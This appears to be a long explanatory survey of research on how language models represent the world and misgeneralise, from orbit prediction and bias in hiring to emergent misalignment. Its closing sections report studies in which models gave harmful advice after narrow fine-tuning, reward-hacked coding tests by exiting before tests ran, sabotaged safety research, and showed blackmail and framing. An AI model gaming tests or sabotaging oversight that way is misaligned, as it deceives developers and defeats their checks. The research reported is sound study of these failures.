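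Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the vectors in the original model and recovered the coordinates of the bins with an R² of about 0.86. Over a range of 100 AU, that leaves a typical error of about 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the Sun. When they plotted a circular orbit with the recovered coordinates, it appeared as four blurred clouds. It would be hard to calculate the distance between two bodies from such a map, and the force can't be calculated without the distance. However, the probe covered only the model's first step. Later layers must contain more exact positions in some form, or the model couldn't have predicted orbits so well.

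To see what improves the map, they trained small transformers on sine waves, a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits. They varied the number of bins, V, and the amount of training data, D. The error of the map followed a simple law:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by 2^1.33, or about 2.5. If the data double as well, the error still rises by 13 per cent. Keeping the error constant when the bins double takes 2^(1.33/1.15), or about 2.2, times as much data. By the same law, going from 128 bins to 7,000 at the same error would take about 100 times as much data.

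Even that may be optimistic. With 7,000 bins, extra data helped much less as the total approached 100 million tokens. Making the vectors longer than about eight entries hardly helped either. Using fewer bins helped a great deal, but it makes the positions coarser. If 128 bins covered 100 AU, each would be about as wide as Mercury's orbit.

The alternative is to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby positions are similar from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. To predict a long orbit, a model uses its own earlier predictions as input, so a small mistake at one step distorts the next. In their tests, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off into space. They corrected this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while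 still requiring the exact next position, which taught the model to compensate for slightly wrong inputs. With the right noise level, numerical inputs did better than tokens for every amount of data they tried.

### Ellipses or forces

Better inputs alone still didn't lead the model to learn Newton's laws. When it could use the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it could use just the last two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

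Newton's law explains why two positions favour the force. Over a short interval Δt, it gives

next position ≈ 2r − r₀ − (GM/|r|³) r Δt²

where r is the planet's current position measured from the star, r₀ is the position before that, and M is the star's mass. The terms 2r − r₀ continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term bends the path towards the star by an amount proportional to the force. A model with only two positions can't trace a curve through a long series of points, so the direct way to improve its predictions is to compute that last term.

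The setting was also easier than the original one. Every system had a single planet, and all the stars had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. If the stars' masses varied, as they did in the first study, the model would need at least three positions, rather than two, to work out how strongly a star pulls. Liu and colleagues also used probes rather than the inductive-bias test, so they showed that the force can be read from the activations, but not that the model would use it on a new task.

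### Whether a larger model would find the right law

*Harvard and MIT Study*, a commentary in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, objected that a larger model might succeed where this one failed, since the largest language models have about ten thousand times as many parameters as its 109 million. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa explained that his team was asking whether models had yet progressed from making predictions to forming world models, not whether they could.

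In a lay summary of *From Kepler to Newton*, the researchers conclude that the key is a few simple assumptions about the physical world, not more data or larger models. Their evidence on model size is thin, since they varied the length of the vectors but didn't train anything close to the size of a leading language model. There is a better reason to doubt that scale is enough. The models that used long histories and fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the ones that computed forces. Training rewards accurate prediction, so a larger model trained on the same orbits would probably fit better ellipses rather than switch to computing forces.

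The designer therefore has to supply something that favors the right abstraction. Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions, which works because Newton's law needs only the current position and velocity. This hint is small, but giving it requires already knowing what kind of law to look for. More varied data might work without the hint. A planet pulled by two stars doesn't follow an ellipse, so a model trained on many such systems would do badly if it had learned only ellipses. Similarly, the Manhattan models developed a detailed map when trained on routes that wandered all over the city, but not when trained on efficient routes.

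General-purpose language models are a different case, because they have read about Newton's law and can run experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested them in 22 simulated worlds whose laws differ from the real ones, and the models were told that the physics might be unfamiliar. To pass, a model had to predict the motion of new particles and explain the law correctly. The strongest of eleven models passed about half the worlds. The model with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations, so the gap between Kepler's accurate predictions and Newton's explanation can appear in much larger models too.

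*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) set a harder task. It placed models in a simulated room where, for example, heavier objects might fall more slowly, and didn't tell them that anything was unusual. GPT-6-Astra discovered the altered law and supported it with experiments in 16.7 per cent of its attempts. None of the other eleven models ever did both. With an explicit task and a clue, GPT-6-Astra's rate rose to 28.6 per cent, but allowing it 500 turns instead of 100 made no difference, because it usually stopped after about 40. Its reports nearly always matched its evidence, but most described only part of the law, such as an attraction between two red balls without how it changed with distance. More capable models can therefore find some laws that weaker ones miss, but they often make accurate observations without finding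 the general rule.

### Building structure into training

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tried to improve the orbit model while still using tokens. They kept the 7,000 bins and a transformer of nearly the same size, but also trained the model to report each planet's angular momentum. This quantity combines the planet's mass, its distance from the star and its sideways speed, and it stays constant throughout an orbit. With the added task, the average squared error of the model's predicted positions over 128 steps fell from 1.08 to 0.14 square AU, although the predictions didn't use the extra output. The results without this task varied widely between training runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

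Forces were harder to predict. Christou and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 25 force labels per orbit and measured how well the direction of its predicted forces matched the true direction, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no agreement on average. The plain model scored 0.34 and the best version scored 0.54. The best version used positions relative to the star and was also trained to predict how its own activations for a planet would change from one moment to the next. A model would score 0.54 if every force it predicted were 57 degrees off, so even the best version was far from Newton's law.

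Adding angular momentum requires the designer to know that the data come from a mechanical system. Next-latent prediction (NextLat), the method Teoh and colleagues used for their improved Manhattan model, works without that knowledge. During training, a small second network takes the transformer's final activation at one position, together with the next token, and predicts the transformer's final activation at the next position. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the prediction error. Afterwards, the transformer can run without the small network.

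This penalizes the model for grouping states by their legal moves. Suppose the activations for cells 1 and 3 are identical and the next move is L. The small network then gets the same input in both cases, so it must predict the same next activation. But the walker from cell 1 is now at the wall and can't go further left, while the walker from cell 3 is in cell 2 and can go either way. No single activation gives the right odds for both, so the model can lower its loss by giving cells 1 and 3 different activations.

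Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model predicts both the next token and the next activation perfectly, each activation is a belief state, meaning it contains everything from the past that matters for the future. Such a model can't merge states that have different futures, but it can still split one state into several, because an activation can contain more than it needs to. This may be why the method improved the Manhattan model's resistance to detours more clearly than its compression score, which falls when a model splits states. The method did make the activations more compact, with about 53 effective dimensions compared with 160 after ordinary training.

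In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, NextLat raised the success rate from 33 to 55 per cent when the small network predicted one step ahead, and to 59 per cent with eight steps. A simpler method that trains the model to predict several tokens at once reached 57 per cent with eight steps, so much of the benefit may come from predicting further ahead. On ordinary language, the average score of models with 1.3 billion parameters on eight standard benchmarks rose only from 58.8 to at most 59.2 per cent, and the models became slightly worse at predicting the next token.

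## How mistaken representations cause wrong answers and unfair decisions

The orbit model predicted positions almost perfectly and forces badly, but nobody relied on its force predictions. In the mid-1990s, researchers found a similar mismatch in models they hoped to use on hospital patients.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts an effort to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One of the methods produced rules that a person could read, including a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment was so effective.

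Suppose that 5 per cent of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 25 per cent would die without it. The average for all patients is 11 per cent. The records only cover asthmatics who received intensive care, so a model trained on these records rates asthmatics as safer than average. This prediction is accurate only if asthmatics keep receiving that care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would send them home without it, and their death rate would rise to 25 per cent.

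This is misgeneralisation. Caruana (2022) noted in slides for a later talk that the same model works well for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. An insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care, and the model predicts that correctly.

The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, the network gave a patient who had died a higher risk than one who had survived 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression. The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma rule too, and they knew several ways to correct for it, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might underestimate their risk, and they might not be admitted.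 With logistic regression, the researchers could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to the records of 14,199 patients. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and learned the asthma pattern again. It also assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause.

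A large language model's weights aren't labelled with concepts such as "asthma", so researchers have to intervene on its internal representations to show which one causes an error. They have done this for some of the facts that models invent and for some hiring decisions. The main studies of sentence patterns, misapplied definitions and dialect measured only the models' outputs, so the internal causes of those errors are inferred.

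### Familiar names and invented facts

When a user asks about an obscure person, a chatbot may admit that it doesn't know or make something up. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for what determines which response a model gives, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong.

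Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find some features that were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The same two features also distinguished the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" from the invented "Turquoise Submarine".

The researchers then asked the chat version of this model 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused nearly all of them. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write to that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had otherwise declined to discuss. Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made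 the model refuse a question about a famous player.

They also traced part of the mechanism. Certain attention components copy facts from the position of the name to the position where the answer begins. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these components attend less to the name, even when the model had learned facts about the person. The edits were large, about twice the length of the whole activation, and had weaker effects in the two larger models.

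*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a corresponding circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a chat, "can't answer" features are active by default, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and let the model answer.

Haiku replied that it could find no definitive record of Michael Batkin when asked which sport he plays. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan and weakened those features, Haiku sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

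The circuit can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers weakened them substantially, the "can't answer" features grew stronger and Haiku eventually refused. Haiku had declined the same question about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, without any change to its features.

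This error is a misapplication of the "known" features, which are a good guide to whether the model can name Michael Jordan's sport but here suppressed a refusal that would have been right. A model can also be familiar with an entity and have stored a false fact about it. In *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a follow-up in several languages, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when tested in Arabic, and steering its entity features still worked on the false answer.

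The interventions give good evidence that these features influence whether a model answers, but they don't fully explain it. Lindsey and colleagues needed edits much stronger than the features' normal activity, and strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The explanation for the false answer about Karpathy is also based on a single example. The experiments show how one kind of invented answer can arise, but they used models from 2024 and don't measure how often 2026 models still give such answers.

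### Answering by sentence pattern

A model can also respond to the form of a question when it should respond to the content. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with sequences of parts of speech. In its opening example, a model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless but has the same pattern of adverb, verb, name, verb.

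To see how such a shortcut arises, the researchers fine-tuned three OLMo 2 models on pairs of related things, such as a place and its country or a work and its genre, with a different sentence pattern for each kind of relationship. They then changed the wording or used another relationship's pattern, such as the genre pattern in a question about a country. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the relationship's own pattern, then with another relationship's pattern.

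| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase with a different structure | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

When the wording came from training but the pattern came from another subject, the models' accuracy fell by 41 to 54 percentage points, and the largest model's fell the most. Replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern was right. But random words reduced accuracy to between 13 and 24 per cent, so the sentence about Paris being clouded is an extreme case. The models usually needed nearly normal wording as well as the familiar pattern.

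Shaib and colleagues regard this as misgeneralisation, because the models learned to rely on the pattern when they should have used the meaning. The experiment's design makes the result look worse than it is. The researchers wrote vague sentences to avoid giving the subject away, such as one saying that a place "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" something. Apart from the names, little except the pattern indicated whether the answer should be a country or a continent. The experiment shows that models readily learn such a cue when it is present in the training data, but it is weaker evidence that they prefer the cue when the meaning is clear.

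The researchers also tested models on existing tasks, including judging whether a tweet was positive or negative. When they replaced words in the instructions with synonyms, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model got 85 per cent right with patterns that counted as familiar and 48 per cent with the others. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69 to 36 per cent and GPT-4o mini's from 100 to 44 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33 per cent with both.

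However, Shaib and colleagues didn't know which patterns each model had seen with which examples. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and as unfamiliar if it hadn't. A model that fails with one wording will often fail with a near-copy of it, whatever the reason, so the method itself produces part of the drop in accuracy. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because they couldn't confirm that those models had trained on the data. They tested no reasoning models, so the accuracy losses are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026.

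### Defining a concept and then misapplying it

The general-purpose models that failed to recognise gravitational forces in a list of numbers could certainly have stated Newton's law of gravitation. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap between stating and using an idea in literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word didn't rhyme.

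Exams can test people's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. An interpretation of a concept determines which texts count as valid uses of it, and a "keystone" is a small set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their interpretation is correct. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of legend, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but interprets the concept incorrectly. If a model can do this, passing an exam designed for people doesn't show that it has grasped the concept.

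The researchers tested whether seven models could define 32 concepts and then use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had done so, they still failed 40 per cent of the time both at producing an example that met certain conditions and at editing a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. They were wrong a little more than a quarter of the time when recognising examples, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

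A model with a single mistaken idea of a concept should apply it consistently. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases. This would be splitting, in which the model treats one concept as several unrelated ones depending on the task. But the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted themselves in only about 2 per cent of cases. DeepSeek-R1 still failed more than half of the editing tasks, so incoherence can't be the main explanation for its errors.

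One objection is that a definition is too easy a keystone, since a teacher would also want to see the student use the concept. The researchers simulated stricter keystones that also required correct answers to several recognition questions, and found that passing them predicted only modestly better performance on further questions. Another objection is that people might fail the tasks too. The researchers' reply is weaker here because it relies on examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, rather than on human scores.

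A second, automated test has a different weakness, because it may count slips as misunderstandings. A model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, then answered them and graded its answers. The researchers also had it write and grade slightly wrong answers. Its grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time, which the researchers consider a lower limit on misunderstanding. But in one example, Claude rejected its own correct answer that two people were third cousins, which may have been a slip in counting generations rather than a misunderstanding of what a cousin is.

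None of these tests examined activations. A model might represent rhyme well but fail to use that representation while writing, like the models that formed a map of a grid but didn't use it to answer questions. The models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, so its failure rates shouldn't be applied to current models.

### Judging people by their dialect

When a model assesses people, the equivalent of splitting is treating two people differently when they differ in nothing relevant to the decision. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for this with 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They inserted each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends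 to be" and compared the probabilities of words such as "intelligent" and "lazy". The overall results were similar when they compared unpaired tweets, which also differed in content.

The adjectives that GPT-2 and two other early models linked most strongly to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", even though the prompts never mentioned race. White American students had chosen the same words for African Americans in a 1933 survey. When researchers asked about African Americans directly, the models' associations were much more positive.

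African American English also affected the models' decisions. They linked its speakers with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard rather than professor or economist. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. When the defendant was already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7 per cent of the time for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. No court decides this way, so the figures show a consistent bias but not how large it is likely to be in practice.

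Larger models were better at processing the dialect but more prejudiced against its speakers. Training on human ratings made what models said openly about African Americans more favourable, but didn't measurably reduce the prejudice against the dialect. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the words that the model linked to African Americans when asked directly rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which had no such training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had it. The words linked to the dialect scored −1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because developers filter out and train against open racism, but not prejudice about dialects. A model can represent a stereotype in its training text quite accurately and still be wrong about the person it is judging.

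The paired tweets had the same meaning, so the difference in output must have come from how they were written. Tests with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the difference. But the study didn't locate the representation responsible, and the newest model it tested was a 2023 version of GPT-4.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted. Models rated the writers of the same tweets either one at a time or with both versions in view, and the bias was greater when they compared the two directly. Employers who use a model to rank applicants would be asking it to make this kind of comparison. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) identifies two possible causes. African American English makes up as little as 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of the documents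 in major training datasets, partly because quality filters remove it. The reward models that score answers during later training also often give higher scores to mainstream English.

### Hiring decisions and an internal correction

Earlier studies of hiring had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed most racial and gender bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that this result depended on how little detail the prompts contained. Karvonen and Marks gave models real résumés from IT workers, changed only the names, to signal different races and genders, and asked whether to invite the candidate to an interview. Each prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

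In the simple version, the four open models' interview rates for the groups differed by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, but returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

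Wherever such a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed.

To correct the bias, Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of the open models. Using a separate set of artificial examples, they took the difference in mean activations between the groups at each layer. They scaled it to allow for how much each entry normally varies, and turned it into a direction u of length 1. They then replaced each activation v with

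v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. Suppose those averages are 4 and 2, so b is 3. A résumé that reads 4.2 along the race direction and one that reads 1.8 both end up at 3, and the rest of each activation stays the same. Setting both to 0 would also make them equal, but at a value far from either group's normal range. When the researchers tried that in the Gemma 3 models, it damaged them so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

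They applied the edit for both race and gender, at every layer and every position in the text. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit reduced general ability by varying amounts, as measured by MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
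| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

The edit also reduced bias when the résumés gave no names but listed membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The models had favoured candidates from the Black colleges, so deleting names from applications would not have been enough to prevent bias. Because the edit used a direction derived from explicit signals of race, its success here suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

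The bias shrank when the researchers changed the suspected representation, which is much stronger evidence of an internal cause than the dialect study provides. But the direction is a difference in means, so it may not represent race alone. The researchers couldn't edit the activations of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, so the cause in those models is still an inference. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors could have gaps of quite different sizes.

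The two studies found bias in opposite directions, against speakers of African American English and in favour of candidates with Black-sounding names or colleges. Training on human ratings may have changed how models respond to recognisable signs of race but not how they respond to dialect. If so, the two biases may depend on different representations, and an edit based on names might not help an applicant whose cover letter is in African American English. Karvonen and Marks tested names and colleges but not dialect. They also compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, and their prompts typically lacked the detailed job description a real employer would supply.

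## When narrow training changes a model's character

The asthma rule fitted the hospital's records, but following it would have sent the wrong patients home. Goals can go wrong in a similar way. A system that learns from rewards may learn to pursue something that merely occurred with the reward in training, and may keep pursuing it when it no longer occurs with the reward.

### An agent that learned to go right

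In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

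An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a program that only ran and jumped to the right at random.

The designers had specified the reward correctly, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level, so the agent's inductive bias determined which goal it learned. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour goals that depend on simpler features or that give more frequent feedback. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of the cases they counted, although nothing in its training had made colour matter more than shape.

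Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to learn to find them anywhere.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, with answers that contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means harmful or deceptive behaviour that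 the developers didn't intend. *Nature* published the study in January 2026.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model misbehaved 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, and it means that most of the model's answers were still acceptable.

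*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's two controls. One model was trained on secure answers to the same requests. The other was trained on the same insecure answers, but the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither model became broadly misaligned.

The teaching version had identical answers but did not do the same damage, so the code alone cannot explain it. Only the request differed, and that changed what the answers implied about whoever wrote them. Someone who hides a security flaw in code for an unsuspecting user is careless or malicious, but someone who writes a flawed example for a teacher is being helpful.

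Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, build this into a general account. On their view, a model that learns to predict text learns to simulate many kinds of people and fictional characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and each training example acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Bayes' rule gives the idea in its simplest form:

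P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | request, character)

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is helpful rather than malicious, and that a helpful character adds an unrequested flaw to 1 answer in 100, while a malicious one does so in 50 in 100. One flawed answer raises the probability of malice from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent, and a second raises it to about 96 per cent. But if the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it about equally often, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect, because strengthening a malicious character is one way to make the insecure answers more probable. However, it doesn't carry out this calculation, and Betley and colleagues used thousands of examples rather than one or two.

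When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching control with GPT-4.1, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but the rate rose to 7.1 per cent when they added that the answer was for a class. GPT-4o reached only 0.3 per cent, and GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. So in GPT-4.1, stating a good purpose had confined the misbehaviour to certain contexts instead of preventing it. An explanation based only on intentions does not easily account for this, since a request for teaching material gives no reason to expect a malicious character.

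### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for this character in the activations. They began by showing that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect as fine-tuning it on insecure code, and that subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers caused broad misalignment too. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than thousands of written answers, so they inferred that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

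Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. For each feature, they compared its average strength on a set of test questions before and after the narrow fine-tuning. They then took 1,000 features whose average strength had risen markedly and added each one to the original model's activations to see whether the model would give harmful answers. This left ten features that strongly controlled misalignment, which the researchers interpreted by reading the texts that most activated each one.

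They called the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. It was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts meant to get around a chatbot's rules by giving it a role to play. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in its strength also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The researchers limited the edits so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent, which makes it less likely that the edits had simply broken the model.

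Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas a feature for satire did produce factual errors. After o3-mini was rewarded for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona, which gives some further support for the idea of a character.

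Narrow training also weakens the model's usual character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the features that had weakened most. The most weakened feature is normally active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in all the affected models. But subtracting such features from the original model did little to make it misaligned, so losing the usual character isn't enough to give a model a misaligned one.

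A little retraining largely reversed the effect. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well, reducing misaligned answers to 0.5 per cent. On a broader set of tests, some behaviours hadn't fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

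But good answers to standard questions don't show that the unwanted character has gone. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 per cent insecure code and 80 per cent harmless conversation. When they asked it plain questions, less than 0.4 per cent of its answers were misaligned. When they asked it to answer the same questions with Python strings, as in the coding examples, 22.3 per cent were misaligned.

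### Harmless facts and an unwanted character

The training examples don't have to be harmful. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the early 1880s. Marks and colleagues explain this the same way they explain the insecure code result. Most people who used those names lived in the nineteenth century, so training on the names favours a character from that time.

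Another of their datasets had 90 questions with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. These questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the researchers mixed them with 3,000 ordinary examples. After this training, GPT-4.1 behaved normally unless a question asked for that format. With the format, in tests by Dubiński and colleagues, it said its name was Hitler 31 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned.

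This result is stronger evidence than the insecure code result that the model inferred a character, because the training data contained no bad behaviour to copy. It also means a developer could remove every harmful example from a dataset and still end up with a harmful model.

### Learning to cheat

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how the same change in character can happen by accident, without the deliberately harmful examples that Betley and colleagues wrote. Developers often train models to write code by rewarding programs that pass a set of tests. A model can earn the reward without solving the problem, for example by ending the program before the tests run. This is called reward hacking. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that a version of Claude that had learned to cheat this way also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination.

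The remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to ask for the cheating during training. If the instructions permit cheating, a model that cheats is following instructions, so the cheating is no longer evidence of a malicious character. Anthropic compares this to the difference between learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play. The method doesn't stop the cheating, but in Anthropic's study it stopped the spread to other behaviour.

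Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated both results with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave the model 103 coding problems with faulty tests and hints about how to cheat. In runs where the model learned to cheat, misalignment rose at about the same time. The measures of misalignment included blackmail and framing a colleague. Misalignment did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the prompt said that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the model cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from this remedy, so its effect may depend on the model or the setting.

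Jose and Stastny then tried to give the model the same permission in advance. Before the coding problems, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. When asked, the model then said it approved of reward hacking, even when challenged. Despite this stated approval, it was more misaligned after learning to cheat than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The researchers suggest that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, in this case between cheating and bad character.

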